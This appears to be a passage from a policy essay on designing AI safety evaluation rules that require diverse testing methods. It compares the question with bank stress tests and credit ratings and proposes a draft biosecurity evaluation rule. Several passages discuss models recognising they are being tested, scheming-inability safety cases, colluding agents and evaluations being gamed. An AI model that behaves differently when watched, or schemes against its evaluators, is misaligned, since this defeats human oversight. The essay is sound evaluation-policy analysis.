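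Michael Barr was the only governor to vote against the proposal. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he repeats the warnings about gaming, similar assets and a model monoculture. He adds that public comments could push the models toward lower capital requirements, because banks would object when a model made them hold too much capital but stay silent when it let them hold too little. Suppose a model has ten errors, five in each direction. If banks report only the five that raise their requirements, correcting those makes the model less accurate on average, because nothing offsets the other five.

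Independent academics could report the other five. But they have less at stake than the banks and usually less data.

The central bank published its 2026 models and changes to them alongside the proposal. Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. According to the proposal, a change to the model of banks' income would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new income model relied on the banking industry's own estimates. He also complained that the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate how much this would lower capital requirements.

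In February 2026 the board kept banks' existing buffers in place until 2027 while it revised the test (Bloomberg Government, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026). In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), Barr saw this as an early case of the stagnation he had predicted, because the buffers would no longer reflect the banks' latest risks. But a single freeze during a change of rules is weak evidence that the models will stagnate in the long run.

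The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the changes on 30 September. According to 鲍's Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the vote was 6–1, with Barr again opposed, and the final rules largely follow the proposals. From 2028, the Fed will base a bank's buffer on the average of its last two stress-test results. It expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

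Under the new rules, banks with large trading businesses will also face two different market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. A bank that arranges its trades to do well in one shock could still lose heavily in the other. But both shocks use the official models, so using two gives no protection against errors in those models.

### What researchers measured and what they inferred

| Case | Who chooses or runs the method | Evidence that firms benefit from leniency |
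| --- | --- | --- |
| German bank models | The bank, with its supervisor's approval | Measured against other banks' estimates and actual defaults |
| American bank models | The bank, with its supervisor's approval | Measured against other banks' estimates |
| Credit ratings | The issuer chooses the agency | Shopping predicted by theory; softer ratings measured |
| Florida and California models | The insurer chooses a reviewed model | Inferred from the incentive |
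| Federal Reserve stress test | The regulator | Gaming predicted, with no estimate of its size |

The strongest evidence concerns firms that run their own approved models, not firms that choose from a list of common ones. A bank can influence its own model in many small ways, whereas a Florida insurer can only choose among a few accepted models and can't alter their results. Insurers shopping for favorable models in Florida may therefore be less of a problem than banks understating risk in Germany, but nobody can be sure without measurements.

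The stress test may soon provide better evidence about the effects of disclosure. Researchers can check whether, after publication, banks buy more of the assets that the published models rate as safer than the banks' own models do. They can also check whether the banks' own stress tests move closer to the official results. If neither happens within a few years, the fear of a monoculture was probably exaggerated.

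A regulator can allow some independent criticism of a method without disclosing it completely. Florida's specialists can examine a vendor's secret code without publishing it, and the Federal Reserve's invented loan portfolios let outsiders check some of its results. Both arrangements give firms less help in gaming the method than full disclosure would, and both are easier to reverse. As Barr points out, a regulator can't make banks forget a published model, so if disclosure turns out to be a mistake, the only remedy is to build a substantially different one.

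## How could a rule require diversity, and what would it cost?

A rule can require diversity and still keep a common test. Every developer takes the same test, and then an evaluator assigned by the regulator checks the result with a method that would fail for different reasons. This keeps most of the advantages of a single method, but it needs a larger number of skilled evaluators, who are probably harder to find than the funding for them.

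### The case for one common method

If one developer's model passes an exam and a rival's passes an agent task, the results don't show which model is safer. The Frontier Model Forum, in a report on outside assessments, says that the lack of technical standards already makes results hard to compare. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, calls for "shared ways to understand these systems". The network's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) adds that repeatable automated tests make it possible to compare models at scale. These are good reasons to give every developer's model one common test, but they don't justify using only that test.

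A common method also gives developers legal certainty, because they know before they train a model what tests it will have to pass. A regulator can offer much of this certainty with several methods if it publishes the pass marks and explains in advance what happens when results conflict. Letting an evaluator pick its own method makes the outcome harder to predict, but it also makes it harder for a developer to prepare its model for the test.

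TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that California, Ohio and Connecticut were each developing their own framework, so companies could face conflicting "best practices" (the Assembly Committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes its letter). This is an objection to having many regulators, not to requiring several evaluation methods. One national law could require two methods, and having many regulators wouldn't guarantee diversity, because all fifty states could require the same bad method.

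A rule requiring one method is easier to enforce, because the regulator needs experts in only one procedure and can easily prove that a developer skipped it. Harder enforcement is a disadvantage of requiring several methods, and there is no good answer to it.

Developers can also pool their money to improve a single method. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million, and if five developers each paid for their own version, they would probably get five weaker trials. One very good method can beat two ordinary ones whose errors overlap. But developers could also pool their money for two common methods, so pooling is mainly a reason to keep the number of methods small.

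Finally, if regulators require a single method, developers can't choose an easier test. That is a strong argument against letting developers pick from a menu of methods, given how issuers can shop for bond ratings, but it doesn't apply to a battery of tests that every developer must run.

The main argument against settling on one method now is that the field is changing too fast. NIST, the US standards institute, gives this reason for leaving specific methods out of its planned standard on AI testing. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, which helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of using "one-size-fits-all tests".

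Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that rigid standards can turn audits into box-ticking, while loose ones can let companies shop for a favourable opinion. They would standardise the steps of an audit and the criteria for sufficient evidence, but let auditors choose their methods.

### A menu

A menu of approved methods prevents an error in one method from letting every dangerous system through. But a developer can try every method privately and report only the best result. Suppose a menu has four methods, each with an independent 10% chance of missing a danger. A developer that picks one at random has a 10% chance of getting a dangerous system approved. If it tries all four and reports one that the system passes, the chance is 34.4%.

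The regulator can make developers register their choice of method before testing. Brundage and colleagues recommend a fuller version of this, in which auditors specify the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. Registration prevents developers from choosing a method after seeing its results, but they can still choose the one they expect to be easiest. The regulator could also limit each method to a third of developers, but that would force some of them to use a worse one.

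### A battery of methods with different assumptions

Using several methods prevents one method's blind spot from deciding the outcome, provided the other methods don't share it. The regulator therefore needs to define "different". It could ask the designers of each method to list the assumptions that must hold for the method to detect the danger, and reject any pair of methods that would both fail if a single assumption were false.

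A virology exam and an agent task would together fail this requirement, because both rely on the model not recognising the test. The exam and a study with human users might meet it, because the participants' skill at using the model affects the study but not the exam.

The lists will omit assumptions nobody has noticed. Before the Hugging Face attack, few evaluators would have thought to list the assumption that the agents cannot communicate. A developer could also game the rule by proposing a second method that is different but too weak to fail any model. The Frontier Model Forum says confidence in a model's safety increases when independent assessors reach similar conclusions by different methods, but this is true only if each method could have found the danger.

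### Assigned or rotating evaluators

A rule that assigns evaluators stops developers from choosing lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. Forbidding payment that depends on the result isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work or continued access.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how even an unpaid evaluator can feel some of this pressure. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR was aware that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and says that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An assigned evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited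 back.

The regulator could also rotate evaluators, since a new one might notice what the last one overlooked. But each new evaluator has to learn how the developer works. METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, partly to clarify how OpenAI had compiled the data and to study a fuller dataset. Rotation also adds little variety if all the evaluators use the same method.

Developers could still obstruct an assigned evaluator by giving slow or incomplete access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

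### A common test plus an independent method

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's own tests from those in which the assessor chooses different methods. A rule could require both a common test, so that developers can be compared, and an independent method to look for what the common test misses.

If evaluators choose different methods for different developers, this design also adds variety between developers. But if developers hire the evaluators, each developer can pick an evaluator whose usual method suits its model. The design therefore works best when the regulator assigns the evaluator.

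### Unpublished tests

A public body could keep a test secret so that developers can't train their models on it. NIST (2026) has launched a voluntary programme that runs models on unseen data in an isolated environment. The first three tasks involve image analysis, but a public body could keep a virology test secret in the same way.

The isolated environment matters because a developer could keep any questions that evaluators sent to its servers. According to Brundage and colleagues, a method that keeps both the test and the model confidential has worked only on small models that aren't in commercial use. For larger models, a regulator may have to rely on the developer's promise not to keep the questions. The regulator can also include distinctive text in the questions, which helps reveal later whether a model was trained on them.

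Developers could also keep trying until they pass. If a dangerous system has a 5% chance of passing by luck, ten independent attempts give it a 40% chance of passing at least once, so the regulator should limit attempts. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the test, but independent specialists could inspect the test confidentially, as they do with Florida's hurricane models.

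### A structured safety argument

Some developers write a "safety case", an argument that a system is safe enough, along with the evidence and assumptions behind it. A regulator could require that the lines of evidence in a safety case not share a weak point.

Google DeepMind argued that a model was incapable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the argument relies almost exclusively on tests of behaviour, without explaining why such tests are enough for so serious a claim, and calls this lack of variety a structural weakness.

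A regulator could check for such weaknesses by removing one assumption at a time. If the whole argument fails when we suppose that the model recognised every test, the evidence is less varied than it looks. Counting kinds of evidence would be a poor substitute. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for example, puts red-teaming and user studies in the same "empirical" category, though they can fail for different reasons.

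This is the most flexible design, but a skilful writer may be able to game it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reviewers see how a system is supposed to work, which may differ from how it actually works. It also says that safety arguments commonly treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

### Publishing results and sharing alarms

Evaluators should register every test and publish every result, including failures and abandoned attempts, whichever design a regulator chooses. Otherwise developers can hide the tests that went badly. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* says that evaluators should by default be as transparent as possible and let others repeat their work where feasible. According to AISI, the paper makes an exception for sensitive details such as biological datasets and ways around safeguards. An evaluator can usually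 report that a model failed, and on what kind of test, without revealing such details.

Developers should also learn of one another's failures before release. A rule could give evaluators three days to report a failure to the regulator. The regulator would then tell the other developers which method found the danger and require them to retest. A legal duty would probably be more reliable than voluntary sharing, and rivals wouldn't have to contact each other directly.

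### Testing the tests

Researchers can learn which methods work best together by planting hazards in models. Suppose they hide a dangerous ability in 40 models and mix these with some safe ones, and several evaluators then test them all.

| Method | Hazards missed, out of 40 | Hazards that both this method and the exam missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exam | 8 | – |
| Agent task | 10 | 6 |
| Inspection of internals | 14 | 2 |

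The agent task works better than inspection when each is used alone, but inspection adds more to the exam. The exam and inspection together miss two hazards, while the exam and the agent task together miss six. With only 40 models, some of this difference could be due to chance, so the regulator should repeat the experiment before relying on the result.

Planted hazards also help a regulator decide when to retire a method. An exam that every new model fails no longer distinguishes between them. If every model passes, the exam may be useless, or the models may not have the hazard it tests for. A regulator should keep such an exam if it still detects planted hazards.

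Approval of a method could also expire automatically, for instance after two years, so that the regulator would have to look at the evidence again. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's AI law, warns that responding to AI too early can entrench ineffective policies.

### A draft rule for one hazard

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model could help people without laboratory training make a dangerous virus. A draft rule might contain these requirements:

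1. The developer provides the model it plans to release and a copy that doesn't refuse requests.
2. A public body gives the copy an unpublished set of questions and agent tasks. The developer gets one attempt per model.
3. The regulator draws an evaluator by lot from a licensed pool, leaving out whoever evaluated the developer's previous model.
4. The evaluator has novices plan and troubleshoot harmless substitute experiments. Half use the copy and the internet, and half use only the internet.
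5. The regulator sets the pass marks beforehand. The model passes the study only if the results rule out a doubling of the novices' success rate.
6. The evaluators publish both results, and the regulator alerts other developers to any failure within three days.

The two methods have different main weaknesses. A model might realise it is being evaluated when it takes the unpublished test, but it is less likely to realise this in ordinary conversations with novices. The novices might use the model badly, but this wouldn't affect the unpublished test. Neither method would detect a danger that arises only when an expert uses the model or when many agents work together.

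Under requirement 5, the models in the 2025 laboratory trial would not have passed, because the trial couldn't rule out a doubling. If a fifth of novices succeed without AI, a study needs roughly 200–250 people to have an 80% chance of passing a model that gives no help. At an assumed $2,000 per person, the study would cost $400,000–$500,000.

The rule also has to settle what happens when the methods disagree:

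| Unpublished test | Novice study | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | Pass | The developer may release the model |
| Fail | Fail | The developer may release the model only with safeguards that an independent red team can't get around |
| Fail | Pass | Release waits up to 30 days while another evaluator checks whether the novices used the model badly |
| Pass | Fail | Release waits up to 30 days while another evaluator checks whether the model recognised the test |

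If investigators can't explain the disagreement, the model counts as having failed both evaluations. This favours false alarms over misses, which is reasonable for a danger that might kill millions of people.

Suppose a model completes most of the agent tasks, but novices who use it do no better than novices who don't. The investigator reads the users' conversations with the model, finds that most never asked it why an experiment had gone wrong, and repeats part of the study with novices who have had a day's training in using AI. If they do much better with the model than without it, the first study missed a real danger. If they don't, the agent tasks may have overstated what the model can do for a novice.

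A developer could still game this rule by changing the model after the evaluation. Evaluators would need to check that the released model matches the one they tested, and a major update would need a new evaluation.

### Are there enough evaluators?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. METR had roughly 21–50 staff and Apollo Research 15–20. AISI had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

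Demand for auditors has grown since then. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois passed a law in July requiring annual independent audits of major developers. The six companies in the White House Accord will need auditors too.

Suppose ten developers each release three major models a year, and a rule requires two methods for each of four hazards. That makes 240 evaluations a year. If each takes four people one month, the work would occupy 80 full-time evaluators. That is possible, but 80 is a large share of a few hundred evaluators, only some of whom know enough about viruses or cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills.

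Having so few large developers also makes it hard for evaluators to be financially independent. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees may threaten the auditor's independence. An AI evaluator with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each, and would need at least seven to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues think that AI may need a higher limit.

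*An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* (2023) raised concerns about too little diversity among evaluators and poor allocation of their effort, and proposed a consortium of developers and evaluators. This could keep its members from all working on the same popular tests, but the developers among them might steer work away from tests they expected to fail.

With so few evaluators, a regulator shouldn't require two methods for every hazard. According to AISI's summary of its advice, France's AI evaluation institute recommends first asking whether an evaluation would affect a decision. A second method is most useful when the harm could be severe and a different result would change whether the developer releases the model.

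### Money, time and access

METR used about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI, which covered the use of OpenAI's models but not the investigators' time. With the cost of the 2025 laboratory trial, the total is $2.3 million. The Illinois law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Assembly Committee's analysis, so this total is less than 0.5% of annual revenue for even the smallest of them. It could be prohibitive for a start-up. Brundage and colleagues warn that small companies might not launch products if they can't manage even a basic audit.

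Time is harder to find, because a study like the laboratory trial takes longer than the days or weeks available before a release. Evaluators could recruit participants and prepare the tasks before the model is ready, but they would still need time to run the study. Accepting an older study of a similar model would save time, but it could carry that study's errors over to the new model's evaluation, as with the EU Code's exemption for similar models.

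Using several methods also means giving more people access to a model. Inspecting its internals requires far more access than asking it test questions, and every extra copy or account gives thieves another target. Developers may worry that evaluators will leak secrets to competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest working on the developer's premises and dividing sensitive information among evaluators. These precautions make sense, but they slow the work.

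### The California Chamber of Commerce's objections

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June 2026 version of SB 813 unless the legislature amended it. The bill planned a standards commission of seven people, and the Chamber argued that no seven people could know enough to judge methods for medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. It also said the bill left unclear whether the standards would be advice or, in practice, requirements, and whether the public could comment on them.

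The legislature later dropped the commission, but the objection about expertise applies to any regulator that must decide whether two methods have different weaknesses. Standards organisations have more experts, but they may be too slow for AI. A regulator could appoint specialist panels for each hazard and let the public comment on their choices.

In an earlier letter about AB 1405, the Chamber and three other trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" as a profession. They wanted certified auditors with clear standards, a duty of confidentiality and penalties for misconduct. This would make audits more trustworthy, but it could make them more alike if certification required every auditor to follow the same procedure. A licence could instead cover competence, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and let auditors choose their methods.

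### Licences, funding and assurance levels

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic asks governments to explore licensing evaluators, to provide or arrange pooled funding for them, and to support new organisations that want to become evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar accreditation programme, with special qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. They also want an oversight body that can have a second auditor repeat an audit, which would show how often auditors disagree.

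Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum organising the first contributions. No evaluator would then depend on a single developer for money. But if the Forum, which is the developers' industry body, also decided who got the money, it might favour methods its members liked. Having the regulator collect and distribute a levy would be safer.

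Brundage and colleagues also mention that insurers could pay, since they have a financial interest in accurate estimates of risk. This could work for ordinary business losses, but an insurer has less reason to care about a catastrophe that its policies exclude. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model yet, because there is little evidence about which works best.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four assurance levels, which describe how confident an audit's readers can be, and recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading developers, since levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at level 4 they can rule out serious deception. A regulator could require a level without prescribing a method. But the levels mainly measure how deeply auditors look and how little they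 take on trust, so two audits at the same level could still miss the same problems.

### Could incentives replace a mandate?

A government could refuse to buy AI systems unless evaluators had tested them with two different methods. Brundage and colleagues see procurement as a middle way between a general mandate and doing nothing. It would let a regulator try a diversity rule on a small scale and drop it if it didn't work. But it wouldn't affect developers that don't sell to the government.

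Liability law could reach more developers. Courts could give more weight to an audit that used methods with different weaknesses, while still deciding for themselves whether the developer had been careful. Giving audited developers full protection from liability would be riskier. Brundage and colleagues warn that granting broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

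A law that requires two good methods achieves little if only one exists. Grants could help fill that gap by paying for methods that no developer has much reason to build, such as better ways to inspect a model's internals, and for the planted hazards needed to test them. The grants would be useful under any rule and wouldn't force anyone to use a bad method.

Incentives have the least effect on developers that are willing to give up government contracts or risk a lawsuit, and these may be the least careful ones. If one dangerous release is enough to cause a catastrophe, good testing by the other developers doesn't help much. A mandate also covers careless developers, but if the regulator chooses bad methods, every developer has to pay to use them.
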